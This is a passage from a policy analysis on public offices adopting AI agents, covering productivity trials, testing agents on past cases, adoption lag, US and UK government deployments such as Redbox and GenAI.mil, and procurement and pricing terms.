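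Both trials tested the assistants of 2024, so their results are a poor guide to what an agent could save today. An office that wants a current figure needs its own trial, preferably with a control group. Such trials have become harder to organise. METR now considers its method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it unclear what counted as time spent on any one task.

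Public offices can avoid much of this by randomising people instead of tasks and counting finished cases instead of minutes. Suppose an office has 400 caseworkers and enough licences for half of them. It chooses the first half by lot and gives the rest their licences three months later. If the number of cases closed per person typically varies by 20% around the average, a trial of this size would reliably detect a difference of about 5.6%. That is just enough to find out whether saving 26 minutes a day leads to more closed cases.

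### Why saved minutes may not become output

Saved time often comes in pieces too small to use. A caseworker who saves five minutes on each of five emails does not get an unbroken 25 minutes in which to start another case.

The slowest step also limits output. Suppose one team can register 60 claims a day, another can assess 40 and a third can pay 50. If AI lets the first team register 72, the office still pays 40 claims a day, and the assessors' backlog grows faster.

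Checking and correcting drafts also takes up some of the time AI saves. Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write without AI. With AI, a caseworker spends five minutes on instructions and eight on checking, and has to rewrite one letter in ten from scratch. The average is then 15 minutes, so the tool saves five minutes a letter, although each good draft saves seven. If more than 35% of the drafts fail, letters take longer on average with the tool than without it.

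Better models do not reduce these costs proportionally. METR points out that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

### A test set of 200 past cases

By testing models on its own cases, an office can learn things that it can't learn from published figures. The following example uses invented numbers for a benefits office that tests one model in spring and its successor six months later.

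The office draws 200 closed cases from the past year and removes the decision and any notes written after it. Two experienced caseworkers decide each case again under the current rules, and a third settles disagreements. If a file lacks something essential, the correct answer is to ask for it, so every case can be solved. The two caseworkers need about 320 hours between them, or nearly nine weeks of one person's time. The office uses another 30 cases to adjust the agent's instructions, so that nobody tunes the agent to the 200 test cases. Its contract forbids the supplier from training on any of these cases.

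The agent runs with the same software and access to records that it would have in live use. The table shows how many cases the original caseworkers and each model got right.

| Case type | Time by hand | Cases | Caseworkers | Spring model | Autumn model | 95% range, autumn model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking that documents are complete | 5 min | 60 | 59 | 57 | 60 | 94–100% |
| Simple change of circumstances | 15 min | 60 | 57 | 50 | 57 | 86–98% |
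| Full assessment with several incomes | 60 min | 50 | 45 | 28 | 38 | 63–86% |
| Conflicting evidence | 180 min | 30 | 25 | 7 | 11 | 22–54% |
| All | | 200 | 186 | 142 | 166 | |

The test set deliberately contains more hard cases than the normal workload, so the office's success rates in live use would differ from the totals of 71% and 83%. If half of all real cases are document checks, 35% simple changes, 12% full assessments and 3% cases with conflicting evidence, the autumn model would get about 93% right.

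The autumn model is clearly better overall. It solved 32 cases that the spring model got wrong, but it failed eight that the spring model got right, which is one reason to re-test whenever the model changes.

To decide what to delegate, the office estimates the staff time per case. If checking a case takes c minutes, the agent fails a share q of the cases, and doing a failed case by hand takes m minutes, the average is c + q · m minutes.

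| Case type | By hand | Checking | With spring model | With autumn model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document check | 5 min | 2 min | 2.3 min | 2 min |
| Simple change | 15 min | 5 min | 7.5 min | 5.8 min |
| Full assessment | 60 min | 20 min | 46 min | 34 min |
| Conflicting evidence | 180 min | 90 min | 228 min | 204 min |

The office makes a separate decision for each type of case:

- **Document checks:** the agent works alone, and staff check one case in 20. Sixty correct answers out of 60 still allow a true error rate of about 5%, but a typical error only means that a claimant gets an unnecessary letter.
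- **Simple changes:** the agent drafts and a caseworker approves. All three of the autumn model's errors were wrongful reductions, so a caseworker works through every proposed reduction in full.
- **Full assessments:** the agent drafts, provided that reviewers notice its mistakes. To find out, the office slips 40 drafts with known errors into the pile. If reviewers catch 30 of them, they miss a quarter, and about 6% of all assessments would go out with an error by the agent. The original caseworkers got 10% wrong.
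- **Conflicting evidence:** people keep these cases. A reviewer has to read most of the file anyway, so the agent would have to succeed more than half the time just to break even.

The same results show how far the office is from the published trend. In this example, success falls as cases get longer, so the success curve applies. Fitting it gives the spring model a 50% horizon of 68 minutes and an 80% horizon of 20 minutes. For the autumn model, the horizons are 125 and 50 minutes. At face value, the office's 50% horizon doubles about every seven months. But chance differences between samples of 200 cases could produce this result if the true growth were anywhere from 1.1-fold, which is a doubling time of more than three years, to threefold, which is a doubling time of under four months. The office can use two rounds of testing to decide what to delegate now, but it would need many more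 to measure how fast the horizon is growing.

The office should therefore take its starting point from its own test and the growth rate from the published trends. To handle three-hour cases with conflicting evidence 80% of the time, an agent needs an 80% horizon of 180 minutes, which is 1.85 doublings above the autumn model's. That would take about eight months if horizons double every 4.3 months, and 13 months if they double every seven. The office can plan to retest those cases in eight months, but it should not promise before then to reassign the people who handle them.

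## Measuring how fast an institution adopts AI

An office that has tested agents on its own cases knows which work it could hand over to them today. It may still need a year or two to put an agent into service, and by then better models will be on the market. How far it falls behind depends on its adoption lag, the time between a model's public release and its routine use in the institution. Governments publish the number of AI systems they have more often than their adoption lag, but readers can learn little from that number about how old the models are or how much work they do.

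### Dating a single system

Two dates are enough to calculate the lag, but more dates help locate the delay. An office can record when staff described the need, money became available, officials signed the contract, officials approved the system's security, the system handled its first live case, and routine use began. It should define in advance when routine use begins, for example in the first month in which the system handles half of eligible cases.

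A long project can still have a short lag between a model's release and its routine use. For example, an office might describe a need in January 2025 and reach routine use in December 2026, 23 months later. If the system runs on a model released in June 2025, the lag is 18 months. If the contract lets the supplier switch to a model released in August 2026 before launch, the lag is four months.

After launch, the model keeps ageing until someone replaces it. If each new model is L months old when it enters service and the office replaces it every R months, the age of the model in use rises from L to L + R and averages L + R/2. With L = 6 and R = 24, the average is 18 months. Halving L would reduce the average to 15 months, while replacing the model every six months instead would reduce it to nine. An office that launches quickly but never updates can end up further behind than a slow one that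 updates often.

Averaging the time to routine use over only the projects that got there gives too low a figure, because it leaves out the projects that got stuck. Suppose ten pilots began in January 2025 and four had reached routine use by December 2026, after 6, 9, 12 and 15 months. Those four took 10.5 months on average, but the other six were still not in routine use after 23 months, so the median for all ten is more than 23 months.

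### The American inventories

A 2020 executive order requires US federal agencies to list their uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 710 use cases in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, 69% more than in 2024. The number of agencies reporting any use cases rose from 21 to 41 between 2023 and 2025. Five large agencies have accounted for more than half of the use cases every year. In 2025, large agencies listed 211 use cases on average, midsize ones 48 and small ones five.

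Among the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% were still in a pilot or had not got that far. Brookings takes this as a sign of rapid growth. Growth does explain part of it, because a fast-growing list contains many new projects. If the list grows by a factor of G a year, every entry takes T years to reach service and nobody removes any, the share not yet in service is

1 − G^(−T)

With G = 1.69, a wait of six months would leave only 23% of entries not yet in service. A share of 60% requires a wait of about 21 months. This estimate is rough because the real wait is shorter if abandoned pilots stay on the list, and longer if clearer reporting instructions account for part of the growth, which Brookings thinks likely.

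A count of use cases is a poor measure of how much agencies use AI, because almost anything can be an entry. Some agencies listed programming languages such as R, occasionally more than once, and some listed the same tool separately for several offices. The Social Security Administration, which pays the country's old-age pensions, has only about 33 entries, fewer than the average midsize agency. The Department of Defense does not have to report, and the lists omit national security uses and anything deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency.

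The inventories don't help much in measuring delay either. Many entries have no permanent identifier, so Brookings had to match them by agency and name. It could follow just over 1,000 of the roughly 2,100 entries from 2024 into 2025. The published list doesn't show whether the rest ended, changed their names or merged with other projects.

Agencies also label systems differently from year to year and office to office. They flagged 351 use cases in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, and 445 in 2025 as high-impact, a narrower category. Two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security applied the 2025 definition differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement treated a system as high-impact only if its output was the principal basis for a decision, while Customs and Border Protection also flagged systems whose output was not. More than 85% of the high-impact systems in service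 lack some of the required information about safeguards.

Two invented agencies with the same workload show what a count can hide.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases in the inventory | 40 | 4 |
| Use cases in routine use | 12 | 3 |
| Eligible cases a month | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Cases handled with AI | 3,000 | 45,000 |
| Share handled with AI | 3% | 45% |
| Average age of the models, weighted by cases | 20 months | 9 months |

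Agency B uses AI for 15 times as much work as Agency A, with models less than half as old, yet Agency A would look ten times as advanced in the inventory. An office that can track only two numbers should choose the last two in the table.

### British figures from 2023 to 2026

The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) provides the best British baseline. It reports on a survey that 87 government bodies answered in autumn 2023. Of these, 37% had deployed AI, typically one or two systems each and 74 in total. Seventy per cent were testing or planning AI, with a median of four projects each. The survey excluded both AI that suppliers build into existing software by default and staff's own use of public chatbots, which are two of the easiest ways for an office to start using AI.

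In 2026, all 30 departments in another survey used AI, up from 81% a year earlier, according to Compare the Cloud's *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI*. Comparing this with the 37% from 2023 would exaggerate the change, because the earlier survey also covered arm's-length bodies and may have defined use more strictly. Compare the Cloud, a trade news site, does not give the new survey's definition, and the only outside comment in its article comes from a partner at a public relations firm. A department presumably counts as a user whether one team has AI or everyone does. At 100%, the figure also can't measure further progress, as with a saturated benchmark.

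Other results from the survey still have room to change. The share of departments that tell staff in general to use AI rose from 10% to 30%, and the share with an AI strategy rose from 35% to 63%. But these figures measure what managers want, and a department can have a strategy without changing how it handles cases. Savings would be stronger evidence, but the figures so far are mainly estimates and targets. The government estimates that wide adoption of AI could save £45 billion a year, about 3.3% of public spending, and HM Treasury has set itself a net savings target of about 1.5% by 2028–29.

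### Where the time goes

US agencies prepare their budgets 18 months ahead, so they have to guess what AI will be able to do by the time they spend the money. The Technology Modernization Fund is one way to avoid this problem, and has paid for more than 60 projects in 34 agencies. But applicants have to submit extensive documents and multi-year plans, and they usually have to repay the money. The fund's authority also lapsed for two months before Congress renewed it.

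**Hiring.** Brookings says US federal hiring is slow, especially for jobs that need a security clearance. Agencies advertised 318 technical jobs requiring AI skills in 2024, but only 160 full-time ones between the start of 2025 and spring 2026. About a third of the advertisements for AI jobs used a faster hiring route, compared with 17% of those for other technical jobs. In Britain, 70% of the bodies in the National Audit Office survey named recruiting or keeping people with AI skills as a barrier to adopting AI.

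**Procurement.** Among American systems whose developer is known, contractors helped develop 72% of those in service but only about half of those not yet in service. Brookings suggests this may be because agencies are getting better at building their own systems, or because the systems they build rarely get past the prototype stage. An agency can find out which applies to it by tracking its prototypes for a year or two.

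**Security approval.** American cloud services need authorisation under a programme called FedRAMP, and each agency must then authorise the system it will run. Both approvals assess a system at one point in time, and a major change typically triggers a reassessment, so each new model can bring another delay. A reform called FedRAMP 20x is meant to shorten the process.

**Data and old IT.** An agent can't use records that it can't reach or that contradict one another. In 2024, the British government expected to have plans by 2025 for its riskiest old systems, but the National Audit Office warned that fixing them fully would take longer. According to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), the ministry responsible for AI reported two delays to Parliament. A method for measuring what old systems cost had slipped from January to autumn 2026 because the ministry needed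 time to find enough staff, and improvements to how government buys AI had slipped from January to September. If the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months, it doubles nearly twice in eight months.

**Legal review.** American agencies need advance approval for some surveys and forms that collect information from the public, and getting it takes six to nine months. This makes it harder to improve a system with feedback from its users. In Britain, 70% of the bodies surveyed in 2023 said central support on legal risks was very important.

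Brookings gives no typical duration for hiring, procurement or security approval, and an average would be of limited use to an office with unusual data or rules. The next table uses realistic American durations for the budget and legal review, and invented ones for the other stages.

| Stage | Length | One after another | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18 months | months 0–18 | months 0–18 |
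| Hiring | 5 months | months 18–23 | months 18–23 |
| Procurement | 8 months | months 23–31 | months 18–26 |
| Security approval | 6 months | months 31–37 | months 26–32 |
| Data and old IT | 9 months | months 37–46 | months 9–18 |
| Legal review | 7 months | months 46–53 | months 11–18 |

The office finishes in 32 months instead of 53 if existing staff prepare the data and start the legal work while it waits for funding, even though no stage is any shorter. Once the stages overlap, faster hiring does not bring the launch forward, because procurement runs at the same time and takes longer. Cutting three months from the security approval would make the launch three months earlier.

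The lag depends even more on when the office commits to a model. If the budget request names a model, that model will be at least 32 months old at launch. If the office chooses one when it signs the contract in month 26, the model can be as little as six months old at launch. The wait for money is the longest stage, but it need not make the model older if the request describes the work to be done without naming a product.

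### Why British pilots did not spread

Britain has tried to move AI from pilot to service faster through the Prime Minister's AI Exemplars, a set of centrally supported projects in different departments. The Government Digital Service's blog post *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments could find worthwhile uses of AI and test them in live settings. In the probation service, AI tools have summarised more than 150,000 meetings. But moving beyond pilots was "slow and resource intensive".

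Teams had trouble producing early evidence of value, partly because their pilots were small. If the trial in the earlier example had 40 caseworkers instead of 400, the smallest difference in closed cases it could reliably detect would rise from 5.6% to about 18%. A small pilot can therefore leave a team with no evidence to show a finance department, even if the tool is useful.

They also had problems with procurement rules and with data that were not ready. Neither problem has to stop a pilot, because a team can buy a few licences and clean a sample of records by hand. A national service needs a much larger contract and a live connection to the real records, so most of the work may remain after a successful pilot.

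Departments also kept doing similar work in parallel, and the central team had to spread its help across many projects. In March 2024, the National Audit Office had already found that government bodies were testing similar kinds of AI and could share what they learned, but GDS was still reporting the duplication two years later. In the audit office's survey, 74% of respondents said support for sharing these lessons was very important.

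The government is now moving to fewer, larger projects, including a national AI tutoring programme. This makes sense for barriers that every team faces, because one good contract or evaluation method can serve them all. But GDS does not report how many Exemplars reached full service or how long they took, so the evidence that large projects will do better is thin. A large project can also take longer to change direction, and if it depends on one model, every office that uses it falls behind at the same rate. Departments could share contracts, security work and evaluation methods without merging their projects.

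### How far behind a lag leaves an institution

If the time horizon of frontier AI systems doubles every D months, a system that lags the frontier by L months has a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table gives this factor for three doubling times.

| Lag | D = 7 months | D = 4.3 months | D = 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
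| 12 months | 3.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 18 | 32 |
| 24 months | 11 | 48 | 102 |

The first row is roughly what the Pentagon would achieve if it met its target of fielding new models within 30 days of release. In the rows further down, the factor depends heavily on D. If an analyst estimates D at 3.6 months, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.9 months, the factor for an 18-month lag is 32 but could be anywhere from 13 to 380. The factor does not depend on the starting level of the horizon, which ErnestScribbler found much less certain than the doubling time.

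If the doubling time is constant, an office with a fixed lag always trails the newest model's horizon by the same factor. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) argues that a fixed lag still becomes a growing gap in capability if progress is faster than linear, which is true when the gap is measured in hours. If the newest model has a horizon of 18 hours and the office's model has a horizon of one hour, the gap is 17 hours. After both horizons double, the gap is 34 hours, but the factor is still 18. The factor grows only if the lag lengthens or the doubling time shrinks.

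The effect of a factor of 32 on the office's service depends on how long the office's tasks are, so the service is not necessarily 32 times worse. Suppose that the office's model has a 50% horizon of two hours on the office's work, that the newest model has one of 64 hours, and that both follow METR's success curve with b = 0.6.

| Task length | Success, model in use | Success, newest model |
|---|---|---|
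| 5 minutes | 87% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 92% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 78% |

The odds of success rise by a factor of 32^0.6, or 8, on every row. An office that does five-minute checks and has staff review every result would notice little except that it makes fewer corrections. For an office that does eight-hour investigations, the newer model could be the first one worth using.

Equal factors can also represent unequal amounts of progress because, as Nguyen and Fithian found, difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. The factor may be even less informative about open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks that are easy to check. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

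A manager can use the factor to decide when to test agents again. If it has reached about four since the last test, agents may now handle kinds of cases they failed before, and retesting them costs far less than replacing the system. The factor alone is not enough to justify a replacement, because it leaves out the price, the cost of retraining staff and the harm from new kinds of error.

### Is a slow pace harmful?

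Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, argues that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption more likely later. Pressure to automate keeps building while an agency waits. After a visible failure or a change in political priorities, the agency has to automate at once, with little time for testing, security or training its own experts. By then the systems are more capable and more dangerous to deploy carelessly, and the agency may have fewer suppliers to bargain with. Gradual adoption would let the agency make its mistakes while the consequences are still small.

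Vaintrob is also concerned about oversight. A regulator that works by hand may be unable to follow companies that use AI throughout their business, and an agency without technical staff has to trust whatever its suppliers tell it. But Vaintrob warns that hasty adoption could expose sensitive data, give outsiders influence over government decisions and leave important work to unreliable systems.

The forecast of a rush is plausible, but it is based more on reasoning about incentives than on past cases. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government in a crisis. Such teams would still need access to records, approved software and staff who know how to work with them, so they can't replace preparation inside the agency.

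Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on the reasons for going slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argued that AI use in high-stakes fields lags decades behind invention, largely because of safety. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic, which performed far worse in hospitals than the company had claimed. Automated systems have also failed in public administration. Brookings cites cases in the Netherlands and Australia that caused severe financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch case contributed to the fall of a government. These systems were not language models, but wrongful demands for money would harm families in the same way if a language model produced them.

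With Rishi Bommasani, they now argue that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than capability will, and that institutions are a source of stability but need serious reform. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of drug development, where faster discovery alone will not bring cures quickly because clinical trials take years. They then ask whether trials could be faster and still safe. They also criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself.

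Both sides therefore want better procurement, more expertise and careful testing, and they disagree mainly about how much harm waiting does. That depends on what happens during the wait. A system becomes safer when caseworkers spend six months testing it and learning to spot its mistakes, but the model just gets older if a finished application spends those months in a queue. An office that has recorded the dates of each step can tell how much of the delay was testing and how much was queuing, and it should shorten the queues before it reduces the testing.

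An institution can also prepare without deploying anything. An office with current test cases, usable data, trained reviewers and a contract it can call on might need six months to introduce an agent, while an unprepared one would need 32. The prepared office can wait for a model that is good enough, and it would not have to skip the tests if it were suddenly ordered to automate. Managers should therefore track how long deployment would take if they decided on it today, as well as the age of the models they use.

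## Buying or building systems that will soon be overtaken

Even an agency that deploys quickly will be using an outdated model within months, so it should choose a system partly by how easily it can replace the model. It can build its own software around a commercial model, buy a finished product such as Microsoft Copilot, or connect several companies' models through a common interface.

### What speaks for each choice

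A finished product is usually the quickest to introduce, because the supplier runs it, updates it and may already have a contract with the agency. But the supplier decides when the model changes and which of the agency's records the product can use. Think Digital Partners' *Why the UK government must harness private sector AI innovation* (2026) argues for commercial tools, noting that projects by the government's own AI team have been relatively small.

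An agency that builds its own tool can connect it to internal databases and design it for work that no existing product does. But it must employ people to maintain the tool, and its staff will compare it with commercial products that improve every few weeks. Few agencies train their own models, and most in-house tools send requests to a commercial model, so the agency still depends on a supplier.

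A common interface is software that accepts requests in one format and passes them to whichever model the agency selects. The agency can use it to send easy cases to a cheap model and hard ones to a better model, or to run two models on the same test cases. Computer Weekly's *How to make AI work for Britain* recommends pooling the government's demand while spreading its purchases over several suppliers, which a common interface makes easier.

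However, the interface can make a good model perform worse. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own adapter than with the standard setup, so an agency that uses the same setup for every model may lose much of the performance it pays for. Models also respond differently to the same instructions, so an office that switches models has to test its cases again.

### Why Britain built Redbox and then closed it

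Redbox was an AI assistant for British civil servants, built by a government team called the Incubator for AI. Before Redbox, according to the public record kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, civil servants had no language model they could use with documents marked "official sensitive". The Cabinet Office had banned ChatGPT. Redbox gave officials a choice of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through one central account, so departments did not need their own.

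The Redbox team kept its own software to a minimum because detailed built-in instructions had helped with some tasks but caused confusing answers in others. It released a new version more than once a week. The ultimate aim was to give every civil servant access, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*. In February 2025, Redbox had about 2,000 users and was gaining 150 a week. At that rate, it would have taken more than 60 years to reach Britain's roughly half a million civil servants.

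Redbox served over 6,000 officials in total, according to the team's *Insights* page, with a peak of 5,330 users. The Copilot trial of late 2024 alone covered more than three times as many. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* explains that technology companies had begun to offer secure language models inside software that officials already used, often under existing deals. The team therefore stopped developing Redbox and retired it in December 2025.

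Redbox lost because a general chat window is easy for a large software company to supply, and Microsoft could put one next to an official's email and documents. Redbox's models were no worse, since it could offer the same ones as its competitors.

Building Redbox may still have been the right decision. Officials got a secure assistant before their departments had bought one, and the engineers applied what they had learned to other tools. The government's announcement doesn't include Redbox's cost, so it doesn't show whether this temporary benefit was worth the money. The US Air Force had a similar experience with an in-house chatbot called NIPRGPT. DefenseScoop reports that more than 700,000 people used it during its development and pilot phase, and that data on their use informed the Pentagon's later strategy for commercial AI.

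Britain has since closed more of its own tools. According to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026), a minister explained that newer, widely available platforms had superseded several of them. DSIT had also paused a strategy meant to help officials decide when to build and when to buy.

### Why one department kept its version

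The Department for Business and Trade copied the Redbox code in 2024 and got it running within a month. *DBT: Redbox* explains that the department then developed the code independently because its staff needed features the original lacked, including audio input, document comparison, connections to internal data and shared document collections for small teams. About 200 people were taking part in the department's trial in February 2025, and around 50 used the tool each day.

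By the time the central team retired Redbox, the department's version had little in common with it. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the department replaced the blank chat window with tools for specific jobs. One checks the arguments and evidence in papers for ministers, another gathers company information from internal databases, and a third, still in development, will help negotiators find precedents in trade agreements. The department renamed the system because the old name led users to expect the central government's product.

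One policy adviser called the checking tool "impressive", but one comment is weak evidence that the system is worth a permanent development team. Apolitical's *DBT Assist* shows that the system has at least survived a reorganisation of the department.

Although the department ran its own software, the model it used was almost a year old by February 2025. The model was Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which the department described as the best available through its cloud provider.

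The central team has also kept some specialised tools, such as Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations. Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent another 22 hours checking the results. It agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. On F1, a standard measure of agreement that gives a fairer comparison, Consult still did slightly better, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

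An agency with a small development team should leave chat interfaces to commercial suppliers and build what those suppliers can't easily copy, such as connections to its records and test cases from its own work. It can keep these when it changes models. The Incubator for AI's Lex, for example, lets AI agents search British legislation, so it becomes more useful as those agents improve.

### The Pentagon's 30-day criterion

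The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, aims to adopt new AI models unusually quickly. In a memo of 9 January 2026, it told its Chief Digital and AI Office to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release (Department of War, 2026). This was to be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. Officials can apply it by asking suppliers how long their previous models took to reach government users.

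The same memo created a board that can waive requirements not set by law, and ordered monthly reports on how quickly the department's main AI projects are deployed. Programme managers must also buy modular systems, documented well enough for another company to connect a replacement part without the main contractor's help. This requirement may matter more than the deadline, because a new model can't go into service quickly if only the old supplier knows how to install it.

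Most of the department's staff access these models through GenAI.mil, an internal website that opened on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini. The department already had contracts with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Vincent, 2025), worth up to $200 million each (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

The clearest measurement of the lag is for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which a Google executive said GenAI.mil users were getting "only eight weeks behind" commercial customers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Salcedo's *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (2026) reports the 27 April announcement, which came between eight and 12 weeks after the model's February release, depending on the exact day. Eight weeks is almost twice the 30-day target, but some users had already tried a preview version for several weeks, so the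 target needs to specify whether a preview counts as deployment.

Adding a new supplier took much longer. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for the platform on 9 February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June the company expected to launch it in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, 2026). It went live on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement and, according to Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), after months of security testing. OpenAI could put a newer model into the product while it waited, so the 203 days are not an adoption lag in the memo's sense. They do show that the first approval of a supplier can take far longer than an update from one already on the platform.

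If time horizons double every 4.3 months, a model that is 30 days old trails the newest one by a factor of about 1.2, and one that is eight weeks old by about 1.3. Missing the target by four weeks therefore makes little difference, and the department could reasonably spend those weeks on tests. After 203 days, the gap grows to a factor of almost three. The best argument for a strict deadline is that officials without one may let eight weeks turn into seven months.

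### Criticism of the rollout

Some staff learned about GenAI.mil from a pop-up message on their computers. A senior Army official quoted in the Lexington Institute's *Google Gemini First Out of the Gate for GenAI in the Military* said people in the office wondered whether they had been hacked. The Pentagon had also published few details about how it would introduce the system. An agency can avoid this confusion with little effort by telling staff beforehand what will appear and what they may use it for.

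The platform has nevertheless gained users quickly. It had more than 1.3 million by April, and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports the most recent figure. But the number of users doesn't show how much work the tools do or how well they do it. The department's evidence of benefit consists of examples it chose itself, such as a Navy recruiting office that built a database in three months after expecting it to take several years.

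The most serious objection is to the memo's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how reliably a model does what its users and overseers intend. The statement is plausible for summarising routine documents, where a person can correct a mistake. But the memo also covers AI agents for planning attacks, where a mistake may be impossible to correct, and it gives no evidence that the same balance of risks applies there.

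### Discounts and approvals for civilian agencies

US civilian agencies can buy AI under OneGov, a set of price agreements that the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates for the whole government. At first, suppliers offered their models for almost nothing. Google charged each agency $0.47 for a year of Gemini, and Anthropic charged $1 for Claude. *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B as agencies weigh future of AI* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA's savings from OneGov had passed $1.6 billion by August. These savings depend on what agencies would otherwise have paid, and many would have bought less at full price.

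In autumn 2026, suppliers began to replace these introductory offers with discounts on actual use. OpenAI switched from a flat fee to a price per token, and agencies get half off, with no minimum order, until the end of 2028 (Robles, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic extended its $1 offer to 31 October (Will, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, 2026), then agreed to a 40% discount on tokens (Wilkinson, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, 2026). Google's $0.47 offer expired on 15 November, and the company extended it again (Will, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, 2026).

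GSA also runs USAi, a platform where agencies can use models from several companies. It was free until September 2026, when GSA began charging for it (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). Agencies that came to rely on free or nearly free AI now have to find money for it in budgets they planned months ago.

A OneGov agreement sets a price but doesn't replace FedRAMP authorisation or the agency's own security approval. The FedRAMP 20x reform replaces much of the written evidence with automated security checks. If these work well, a supplier can repeat them after an update without writing new documents. A discount on the newest model is of limited use until an agency can approve new models as fast as suppliers release them.

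The size of a discount also matters less than it seems. The price of achieving a given test score has been falling by a factor of about 13 a year, so an agency that can switch to the cheapest suitable model would halve its costs in a little over three months without any discount.

### A bill that rises while prices fall

Agencies that pay per use have to forecast how much their staff will use AI as well as what each task will cost. If use grows by a factor u and the price per task falls by a factor f, the bill is multiplied by u/f.

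Suppose an agency with 2,000 staff uses AI for short requests, such as summarising an email, and for longer tasks that an AI agent carries out in many steps. In this example, which uses invented figures, the price of short requests falls by three quarters each year because older, cheaper models can handle them. The price of agent tasks only halves each year because staff keep moving to newer models.

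| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests | 4 million | 8 million | 12 million |
| Price per request | 2 cents | 0.5 cents | 0.125 cents |
| Agent tasks | 10,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Price per agent task | $2 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Cost of short requests | $80,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
| Cost of agent tasks | $20,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| Total bill | $100,000 | $140,000 | $215,000 |

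Both prices fall every year, yet the bill more than doubles. A finance officer who applied the second year's prices to the first year's use would budget $30,000 and receive a bill for $140,000. Flat fees make this mistake more likely, because an agency that pays $1 however much it uses has little reason to measure its use, so it should start measuring before the flat fee ends.

The bill for AI is also a small part of the total cost. If a member of staff costs $45 an hour and needs ten minutes to check each agent task, checking costs $7.50 per task, or $3 million in the third year. The agency still gains if the same task takes half an hour by hand, because it saves 20 minutes each time. A model that costs twice as much but shortens the check by one minute would be a better purchase, because it adds 50 cents to the price of a task and saves 75 cents of staff time.

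A monthly spending limit protects the budget, but it can stop a public service in the last week of the month. The agency can set a lower limit at which routine requests move to a cheaper model, if it has tested that model on the same work.

### Contract terms for a model that will change

A contract for an AI system should specify the work and the test the system has to pass, rather than name a model. The agency also needs the right to move to a newer model and some protection when the supplier changes models, since a better model can still fail cases that the old one got right. A large supplier is unlikely to delay an update for one agency, so the agency could more realistically ask for a period in which both versions are available.

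The notice period for withdrawing a system should be at least as long as the agency needs to switch to another. If the agency needs one month to test the replacement, one to correct the instructions and three to renew the approval, 90 days' notice leaves it without an approved system for two months.

Suppose an agency signs a two-year contract at $100,000 a year for work that models have been able to do for some time. Suppose also that the market price of that work falls 4.7-fold a year, the rate Roodman and Bye found for older levels of performance. At a fixed price, the agency pays $200,000 in total. If the contract adjusts to the market price after a year, the agency pays about $121,000, and with quarterly adjustments about $74,000. These savings depend on tying the contract to the market price of the work, because the price of any one model falls much more slowly. If the contract instead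 adjusts after a year to the price of the original model, and that price has fallen by 10%, the agency pays $190,000.

OpenAI's agreement with the GSA has "most-favored pricing" protections, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026). Such a clause normally entitles a buyer to the best price the supplier gives comparable customers. The clause doesn't help if a competitor is cheaper, and a percentage discount doesn't stop the supplier from charging more for its next model.

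**Data portability.** An agency should be able to move its documents, instructions, test results, records of past decisions and any agents its staff have built to another supplier in a usable format. By April 2026, GenAI.mil users had built more than 100,000 agents, many of them with a Google tool. If only a tenth are worth keeping and each would need two hours to rebuild elsewhere, changing supplier would take 20,000 hours of work.

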